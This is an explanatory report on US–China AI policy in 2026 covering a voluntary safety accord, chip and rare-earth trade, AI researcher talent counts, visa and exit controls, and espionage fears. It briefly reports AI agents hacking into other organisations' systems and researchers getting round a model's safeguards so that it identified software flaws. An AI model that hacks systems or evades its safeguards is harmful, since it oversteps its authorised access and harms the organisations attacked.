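| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to review the findings | First meeting by 31 January 2027 |

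The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the companies already did part of what it calls for.

Only timing connects the accord to Xi's visit. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Those fears had grown after AI agents from OpenAI hacked into other organisations' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed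 stricter guardrails. Trump himself treated China as a reason to do less, and said on the same day that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

There is slightly more evidence connecting the federal task force to the US–China meetings. Trump first mentioned an "AI force" on 19 September, the day before Bessent and He discussed AI in New York, according to Reuters' *Trump says he will create ‘AI Force’, name AI czar*. On 4 October he announced it as the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and has no regulatory powers.

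At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It did not discuss new laws, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter raises the question of whether to make such warnings compulsory.

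Three weeks earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up the incident channel. American officials can't warn China about an accident that no company has reported to them, so the channel gave them a practical reason to want domestic reporting. But the White House has not drawn this connection in public, and the summer's hacks were reason enough to want reporting. In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for government review of the most advanced models, apparently because of their hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some form of task force was likely even without Xi's visit.

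One American measure closely matches a summit text. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Four days earlier, the White House had said that Xi had agreed to the new term.

### What changed in China

China also issued a safety document soon after the Washington summit. On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines calling for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that the technology stays "safe, reliable and controllable". According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the guidelines set a direction and leave ministries to write the rules. Many of the 19 measures are about spreading AI through industry and relying less on foreign technology.

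The guidelines carry out a policy that Xi had already set at home. He used almost the same phrases, in the same order, when he addressed the party's Politburo in April 2025, six months before he met Trump in Busan. The guidelines' timing suggests that the talks may have affected when they appeared, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Chinese policy on chips did not follow the friendlier mood. A summit can lead to an offer of chips, but it evidently can't make the Chinese government want to depend on them. After Trump allowed H200 sales, China declined to import the chips in large numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government preferred to support China's own chipmakers and use computing power in other countries. It had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

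The link to the talks is much clearer in trade. In November 2025 China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year as its part of the Busan deal. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended for two months its suspension of measures against 16 American companies on an export control list and 11 on a list of "untrustworthy" entities. The ministry gave the latest round of trade talks as the reason, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026). BIS had extended its own suspension four days earlier without citing the talks.

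Suspending a rule did not restore supplies, however. CBS News reported that in September 2026 the two governments were still working to return rare-earth shipments to what the White House called "appropriate levels". In November shipments were still slower than American officials wanted. China had kept an older licence requirement from April 2025, which lets officials slow exports without issuing a new rule. Judging the effect of Busan by published measures alone would therefore overestimate it.

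### Waiting for the next summit

Summits may have affected American chip policy in 2026 most by delaying decisions. Opponents of a new restriction can simply cite the president's travel plans, which leaves its supporters to argue that it can't wait a few weeks. After the September summit, the next planned meeting was never more than eight weeks away, so opponents could always make this argument. According to the Los Angeles Times, the slow decision on overseas data centres gave China months in which it could use American chips.

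The Chinese government benefits from this and may understand that it does. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, said that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, though its patience has limits. Congress is less constrained by the timing of the presidents' meetings. In April 2026, a month before Trump went to Beijing, members introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

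Summits do not always have this effect. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, four weeks before Biden met Xi in Woodside, and again on 2 December 2024, about two weeks after they met in Lima. It might have waited for the Lima meeting to end, but it clearly didn't wait for the Woodside one. The delays of 2026 probably owe more to how much Trump values his relationship with Xi than to summits in general.

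A government could also delay a safety rule before a summit, either to keep it as a bargaining chip or to see what the other side would accept. No such case is publicly known in either country. Trump resists new AI laws because he thinks they would make America lose its lead, an objection that applies with or without a summit. His administration also limited access to Anthropic's strongest models in June rather than waiting until after the September visit.

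### What would settle the question

Dated drafts would be the best evidence that rules were delayed for a summit. If the Treasury had finished a data-centre rule in August and someone had replied that it should wait until Xi had gone home, that would prove the delay. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators could ask who held up the Megaspeed listing and why. Licence records would show whether officials also slow or speed up approvals before a meeting, which published rules can't show.

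The affiliates rule, which returns on 10 January 2027 unless the administration acts, offers a test of how much the presidents' friendship affects policy. If the rule returns after a warm meeting in Miami, the friendship matters less than its defenders think. If the meeting doesn't happen and the bureau extends the suspension anyway, the extension is due to the trade negotiators and China's rare earths. A warm meeting followed by an extension would be the least informative result, because every explanation predicts it.

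Outsiders will probably never see the Chinese drafts, but they can compare wording, as with the October guidelines, and look for provisions in Chinese rules that are hard to explain without the talks. One example would be an instruction telling AI companies which accidents the government must report to the United States.

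## Where leading AI researchers study and work

Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, part of an American think tank, published a count of the world's leading AI researchers on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi held their main talks at the White House. They found that more of these researchers work in China than in the United States, which had been far ahead three years earlier. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley's pull on China's best AI researchers was "fading fast".

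More AI researchers now work in China, mostly because Chinese universities produce far more of them than they used to and more of those graduates take jobs in the country. A few prominent researchers have also moved there from the United States. The difference matters for the dialogue because a scientist who has always worked in Beijing may have none of the contacts in California that a scientist who moved from there still has.

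Most of the evidence comes from a single conference, NeurIPS, held each December. It is among the most prestigious in machine learning and accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. The talent studies define a leading AI researcher as anyone with an accepted paper. Papers don't list nationality, so the studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

### The Paulson Institute's trackers

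People once saw these counts as a problem for China. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute, found that the number of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China had grown nearly tenfold in a decade. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* called this a brain drain because so many of those authors had left the country.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the main results of MacroPolo's first Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. China was already the largest source of talent, with 29% of first degrees compared with 20% for the United States. But 59% of the authors worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. Even among those with a first degree from China, 56% were studying or working in the United States and 37% in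 China.

In the second tracker, which covered NeurIPS 2022, 47% of authors had earned their first degrees in China. 42% were at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. The share of researchers working outside their country of origin fell from 55% to 42% between the two trackers, according to Segye Ilbo's *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지… 해외 인재 끌어당기는 中*. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series.

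### Carnegie's count for 2025

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors, about 40%, for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The career histories came from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results.

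In 2022 the United States had 46.4% of these authors and China had 27.1%. Three years later China had 40.6% and the United States 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

Nearly all of China's share consists of authors who took their first degree in China and work there. In 2022, about 46% of all authors had a Chinese first degree, and about 57% of those people worked in China, which comes to 26% of all authors. In 2025 the figures were 57% and 69%, which comes to 39%. The rest of China's share, roughly 1% of all authors, had studied elsewhere and moved to China.

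A larger supply of Chinese graduates and a higher rate of staying in China contributed about equally to the 13-point increase. If only the supply had grown after 2022, the product would be 0.57 × 0.57, or 32.5%, a rise of about six points. If only the staying rate had risen, it would be 0.46 × 0.69, or 31.7%, a rise of between five and six points. The remaining point or so comes from the extra graduates also staying at the higher rate.

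The American decline also has two parts, a smaller share of home-trained researchers and a smaller share of researchers from abroad. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 623 of the 3,153 authors traced in 2022 had American first degrees, compared with 1,369 of the 10,280 traced in 2025, so their share fell from about 20% to 13%. Around 90% of them worked in the United States in both years. Home-trained researchers working in America therefore fell from roughly 18% of all authors to 12%, while those who had come from abroad fell from 29% to 22%. About half of America's 12-point loss happened because its own graduates became a smaller part of a much larger conference.

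The conference grew from 9,617 authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. If Carnegie's percentages hold for all of them, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,500 to 8,800, and the number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400. By this measure, America's research workforce nearly doubled while its share of the total fell.

Ma and Yang say more Chinese graduates are staying probably because jobs are easier to find in China's booming AI industry and American visas are harder to get, but their data can't separate the effects of the two. The size of China's universities more simply explains the growth in supply. In 2020 they awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

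China's lead in the 2025 count is less certain than the shift toward China since 2022. Ma and Yang could trace only authors who kept their profiles up to date, and their sample has too many academics and too few company researchers. China leads by 6.4 points among the 40% they traced. The countries would be level if the untraced 60% were 4.3 points more likely to work in the United States than in China, which is quite possible because many of the biggest AI employers are American. For the United States to still have its 19-point lead of 2022, the untraced authors would have to favour it by 36 points, which is hard to believe.

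### What "30 to 1" counts

Carnegie also reports a ratio of 30 to 1 in talent flows between the two countries, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article in The Straits Times, describes this as 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one in China who "made the opposite journey". A reader could take that to mean that 30 Chinese researchers leave for America each time one goes home.

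Carnegie's ratio compares researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with researchers who have American first degrees and work in China. Someone who left Shanghai in 1995 counts towards the 30 in this ratio just as much as someone who left last year. Researchers with Chinese first degrees who return home from the United States stop counting towards the 30 but aren't added to the other side, even if they have American doctorates.

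The imbalance is also partly due to the different numbers of people who could have moved in each direction. The 2025 sample has 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees and 1,369 with American ones. If both groups were equally likely to work in the other country, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. The actual ratio was 30 to 1, so a Chinese-trained author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained author was to work in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 20 times.

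The earlier figure depends on very few people, so this large drop could reflect a difference of only a few researchers. About 630 Chinese-trained authors in the 2022 sample worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 46 to 1 would mean no more than 14 American-trained authors in China. Five more would have lowered the ratio to about 34 to 1. The ratio is good evidence that very few Americans go to China to do AI research, but poor evidence of whether that is changing.

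Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and "net loss" of 1,729 for China can mislead in the same way. China's loss is the difference between the 5,903 authors in the sample who took first degrees there and the about 4,170 who work there now. It built up over their careers, not during 2025.

### Staying in America

Sheehan, who had worked on the first Paulson tracker, and Zhuang followed the same people over time to find out whether researchers already in the United States were leaving. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied in the United States. In late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

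Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google and Nvidia, and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities.

With a sample of only 100, the true share still in America could be from about 79% to 92%, by the usual margin of error. The people sampled were also publishing at a top conference by 2019, so they had better prospects in America than most graduates. Even so, the result rules out a mass departure of that generation before late 2025.

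The United States has lost more researchers in other sciences than in AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that over 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of recent graduates. It also describes a study of elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, which found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes the wider trend to more hostile American policy and larger research budgets in China. AI may differ because American companies offer AI researchers more pay and computing power than a chemist could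 expect.

The American share can fall even when retention is high, because most of the authors are new. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, so at least 16,000 of the 2025 authors, or 63%, were not among those from 2022. The United States could have kept every researcher it had in 2022 and still lost share if most of the newcomers were in China.

A careers officer at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about half of the university's engineering graduates applied for American doctorates before the pandemic and only around 20% do now, Segye Ilbo reports. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States is better at keeping Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones. One reason, Sheehan said in a KrASIA article, is that China now has "lots of opportunities" to do the best AI research, whereas five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do it had to come to America.

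This decline has not made American AI less dependent on Chinese talent. Carnegie found that the Chinese-trained share of researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. A smaller proportion of Chinese graduates go abroad, but there are so many more graduates that the number leaving has still grown.

### DeepSeek's authors and recent returnees

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, surprised American investors with a model that seemed to rival far more expensive ones. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University traced the education and careers of 223 researchers who co-wrote the company's first five papers. They found that 24% had American ties, and that 63% of this group had spent just one year in the United States.

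Their update for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 authors. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. The 80 with some American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions are training researchers who leave, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that nearly nine in ten stay. Both can be right, because a study of a Chinese company's authors mostly includes people who chose China. If 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 100 go home, and a company in Hangzhou hires 20 of those 100, everyone at the company with American training will be a returnee, even though 90% of the original group stayed in America. The 70.3% describes who works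 with DeepSeek and is very weak evidence of how likely a Chinese student in America is to leave.

The DeepSeek study is more informative about people who never left China. Even if all 85 authors with unknown careers had worked abroad, 41% of the total would still have entirely Chinese careers. This group includes ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. So China can build a company close to the frontier with many researchers who were never subject to a US visa decision.

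Returns to China may be speeding up. Three recruiters in China and San Francisco told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had together helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from single digits the year before.

The increase is striking, but 30 people is not many. An analysis by The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have Chinese first degrees, which would be about 3,000 people in 2025. Ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 went to China in six years, or a little under 2% a year. At that rate, about 50 of the 3,000 would leave for China each year without any increase in departures. The recruiters see only the moves they arrange, though, and those may have increased because the recruiters won more business, rather than because more researchers were leaving. They also don't count people who moved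 to the United States in the same months.

The seniority of returnees may matter more than their number. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. While there, he was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which has since raised more than $1 billion. Many American start-ups build on its Kimi models.

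Yao Shunyu belongs to the more recent wave. He graduated from Tsinghua's Yao Class, an elite computing programme founded by Andrew Yao. At Princeton he worked on ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. He then helped build two of OpenAI's agents, Operator and Deep Research. Tencent hired him in December 2025 as its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems that run them.

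According to Segye Ilbo, Chinese companies attract such people partly with this kind of authority. ByteDance made a similar offer to Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, and had him report directly to its chief executive. The recruiters also said that, after tax and living costs, a Chinese offer is sometimes worth more than one from Silicon Valley. Another attraction for robotics researchers is Shenzhen, where they can replace a broken part the same day.

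### What conference papers miss

A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who spends three years improving a secret model may publish nothing in that time, and so drop out of these counts without having moved. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists to show a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Researchers who published at AI conferences were more likely to make that move.

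Unpublished company research could distort the comparison between countries. Google was the top workplace for NeurIPS authors in 2022, while Peking University ranked first in 2025 and Tsinghua second. Google would fall in that ranking if it let its staff publish less, even if it hired more researchers. Across the whole conference, China leads by about 1,600 authors. American AI companies employ enough researchers that secrecy alone might explain that gap. But secrecy could hardly explain the whole shift since 2022, and Chinese companies also keep some of their work secret.

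Evidence from inside the companies is patchy. According to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a republished Economist analysis, a leaked list showed that half the first members of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory came from China. Only 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but the credits also included designers, managers and marketing staff.

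Conference data also take years to reflect a change in policy. Many researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2025 were doctoral students who had decided between about 2019 and 2022 which country to study in. During those years, the pandemic closed borders and some Chinese students faced new American visa limits, which may explain part of the rise in China's staying rate. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 can have affected the 2025 figures, and students who choose a doctorate because of this year's rules may not appear in large numbers until about 2030.

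The Economist used MacroPolo's method to trace almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports that 51% of them earned their first degree in China, six percentage points below Carnegie's figure, which comes from a different sample of the same conference.

| Count | Authors traced | First degree: China / US | Workplace: China / US |
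|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson, NeurIPS 2019 | 675 | 29% / 20% | 11% / 59% |
| Paulson, NeurIPS 2022, as cited by Sheehan and Zhuang and Segye Ilbo | Not given | 47% / not given | 28% / 42% |
| Carnegie, NeurIPS 2022 | 3,153 | 46% / 20% | 27% / 46% |
| Carnegie, NeurIPS 2025 | 10,280 | 57% / 13% | 41% / 34% |
| The Economist, NeurIPS 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 51% / 12% | Not given |

Chance probably doesn't explain the six-point difference. Co-authors often come from the same place, so a sample of 600 papers is less informative than a sample of 4,000 separate people would be. But even if it were only as informative as a sample of 600 people, the margin of error would be about four points. More likely, Chinese-trained authors were somewhat easier to trace through OpenReview profiles, or the two teams treated incomplete careers differently. The 2022 figures for the American share also differ by four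 points, although they describe the same conference. A gap of five or six points between two countries is therefore about as large as the difference between careful counts.

Attempts to count every AI researcher disagree far more. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes another report that gives nearly the same total for China, 52,000 in 2024. But that report's American total, according to a repost on NetEase, is more than 63,000. The United States has either about a quarter as many AI researchers as China or about a fifth more, depending on who counts as an active researcher. Officials could therefore cite a respectable figure to argue either that America is losing or that it is winning.

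### People who know both countries

If researchers' ties help the dialogue, the most useful people are those with colleagues in both countries, such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of IDAIS. Fewer of the Chinese researchers starting out today will have had careers in the United States. In Carnegie's samples, the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who worked outside China fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2025.

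The number of Chinese-trained authors working abroad is nevertheless still growing. Applying Carnegie's percentages to the whole conference gives about 1,900 in 2022 and 4,500 in 2025. More of those who leave may also be coming back. The Economist found that the share returning from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Far fewer researchers educated elsewhere go to work in China. Only 3% of authors working there took their first degrees in another country, so few American researchers have first-hand experience of Chinese laboratories.

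A career in both countries may not make someone useful to the talks. The talent studies record degrees and employers, but not who discusses safety with foreign colleagues or advises a government. Yang Zhilin wrote some of his best-known papers with influential American co-authors, yet his company is at the centre of the distillation dispute.

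## How controls on researchers' movement affect the talks

Both governments try to control where AI researchers go. The United States limits which foreigners may enter and what they may see there, while China increasingly limits which of its own people may leave. People who value ties between researchers fear that these rules will leave the talks with fewer specialists who know both countries. People who worry about espionage think each researcher who moves gives the governments another possible theft to quarrel over. The rules' effects on scientists are much better documented than their effects on diplomacy, although students became part of one US–China deal in 2025.

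### American visas and research rules

Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Trump imposed the ban and Biden kept it. The government has not published a list of the organisations. In May 2025 Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* describes shorter visas and more refusals for Chinese researchers in science and engineering. Ibemere's *Good News as US Begins Visa Approval After Court Issues Order* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has announced an overhaul of its rules for foreign students and exchange visitors.

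The courts have not settled whether the government can charge a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025 Trump told employers to pay the fee for certain new visas, mainly for workers still abroad. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the agencies' rules for collecting it, but Trump extended the fee for another year on 18 September. More than 700 petitions had included the payment by then (Caldwell 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*). A court in California also blocked the fee at the end of that month. The immigration service has since begun approving petitions without it, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*. The service says it will collect the money if higher courts lift the orders, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000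 fee update US approves petitions without payment*.

The $100,000 H-1B fee misses most Chinese graduates who finish a doctorate at Stanford and take a job at Google, because they are already in the country. In August 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 that would apply to them too, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. The proposed fee matters more for AI, but neither fee singles out China, and Indians receive far more H-1B visas. That may be why Trump could sign the extension of the $100,000 fee six days before his White House talks with Xi without visibly affecting them.

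Research-security rules apply to scientists who are already at work. A 2021 presidential memorandum requires anyone seeking a federal research grant to disclose foreign funding and posts. A 2022 law also bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. These rules greatly affect university professors but hardly affect engineers at OpenAI, whose salaries don't depend on grants.

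### The order that cut off Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

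Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rules normally exempt permanent residents, so a Chinese engineer with a green card might have kept access to Anthropic's models under a narrow reading of the order, though Anthropic's statement mentions no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

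The order was a response to a way round Fable 5's safeguards, not to a quarrel with China. Amazon researchers had found the method and used it to get the model to identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's letter ending the controls expressly covered deemed exports, so foreign staff could return to work on the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

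AI companies worry more about the precedent than about the 18 days, since the government could issue a similar order for any future model. A Chinese safety researcher in California might then be unable to test the systems whose risks the two governments are discussing. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from Trump's June executive order after companies objected, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

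### Chinese exit controls

China has made it easier for foreign researchers to come. Its K visa, introduced on 1 October 2025, lets young science and technology specialists enter repeatedly and stay for long periods without a sponsor.

Chinese citizens who work on advanced AI face tighter travel rules. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared leaks, theft and poaching. By May 2026 people on strategically important projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Officials later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*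 (2026).

Both accounts come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the government has published no such rule. But China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Treating the staff of private AI companies the same way is new.

A separate, public regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026, nine days before the Washington talks. It lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country who has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that the regulation doesn't define that danger or say how long a ban lasts. Officials might also give no advance notice. American export rules apply to people only when they pass on technology,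 whereas this regulation can stop them from travelling.

China's internet regulator said the measures do not target ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Most AI researchers are probably in no danger. But an engineer invited to describe a safety test abroad may not know whether the details count as a technology export, and can avoid the question by staying home.

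### Experts who know both countries

Andrew Yao, who helped present the IDAIS red lines to Chinese officials in 2024, is the closest documented example of a researcher with a career in both countries carrying ideas between them. No public account describes such a researcher briefing both governments before an official AI session.

Moving home can also weaken the ties that made a researcher useful, and some scientists who return to China lose their international collaborators, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education. There is some evidence that training abroad shapes institutions over decades. According to Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, China modelled its main science-funding agency on the American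 one. However, agreeing on how to handle a dangerous AI model is much harder than copying a grant system.

### Spies in the laboratory

Fear of espionage is well documented, and prosecutors have proven at least one theft in court. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. He had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

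Other warnings about spying have less evidence behind them. In autumn 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was 90% certain that China already had spies in both companies. Coxon gave no evidence but called for compulsory background checks, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reported that Paul Triolo called the claim irresponsible. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI worker for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. The arrest set off a debate about foreign staff in general, but the suspect was Saudi, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*.

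Even if Coxon is right, almost every Chinese employee could be innocent. Suppose a company employs 500 people from China, and each independently has a one-in-200 chance of being a spy. The company would have about a 92% chance of employing at least one spy (1 − 0.995^500), but on average it would employ only two or three. Excluding all 500 would shut out about 497 innocent people.

Coxon argued that racing ahead gains the United States little, because China could steal its advances at any time. That lowers the value of winning the race and makes a deal on restraint easier to reach. But officials who believe Coxon could just as easily decide to trust China less. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have responded to the threat of espionage by hiring from American intelligence agencies. No public report links an accusation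 against an individual researcher to a cancelled or shortened session of the official AI talks.

### Students as part of a deal

A government that treats talent as a national asset can also bargain over it. In June 2025, two weeks after Rubio threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas, Trump presented their access to American universities as a concession in the London deal on Chinese magnets and rare earths. He said the United States would give China what it had promised, including "Chinese students using our colleges and universities".

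In the 1950s, American officials suspected Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and kept him from leaving the country for five years. They let him go in 1955, when ambassadors from the two countries were meeting in Geneva and the United States wanted its own citizens back from China. That September the ambassadors agreed to let civilians go home, their only formal agreement in 15 years of talks. Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. His case supports both views of migration, because arguing over people produced a rare agreement, while American suspicion gave China one of its most valuable scientists.

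Neither government is known to have bargained over AI researchers in the AI talks, but both describe them as assets. Chinese officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, and they eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them.

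### Who can attend a safety meeting

Meeting organisers can avoid American visa rules fairly easily. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams meet in neutral countries, and in 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly for people who had trouble getting visas. Chinese exit controls are harder to avoid because they apply whether a researcher is travelling to Singapore or San Francisco. Only a meeting in China avoids them. For example, Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing, which would not have required permission to leave the country.

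No public report names a researcher whom officials kept from an AI safety meeting under the 2026 rules. In the closest earlier case, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the founder of a Chinese AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States on the government's instructions. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder had turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, but that may have been his own choice.

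Yao and Zhang both signed the IDAIS statement in London in April 2026, so the travel limits don't stop every senior scientist. But both are professors, and the new limits apply to company staff, who know how the strongest Chinese models behave. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would need someone with that knowledge.

### The China Initiative and departures

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it under that name in February 2022. According to Simon, MIT Technology Review counted at least 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. In many others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese appointments or funding. About a third of the cases had led to convictions by 2021, though some were still open.

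Several prosecutions of academics failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. Four months later, prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of MIT, whom they had accused of concealing ties to China when applying for a grant.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Kim's *Coming Home* reports that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and considering a move is a weak sign of making one. In March 2025, Nature surveyed more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, not only those of Chinese descent, and about 75% were considering leaving because of Trump's policies.

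Kwan reports that 65% of respondents to the 2021–22 survey were concerned about joint research with China. A scientist with that concern might turn down a joint meeting on AI even if both governments would allow the trip.

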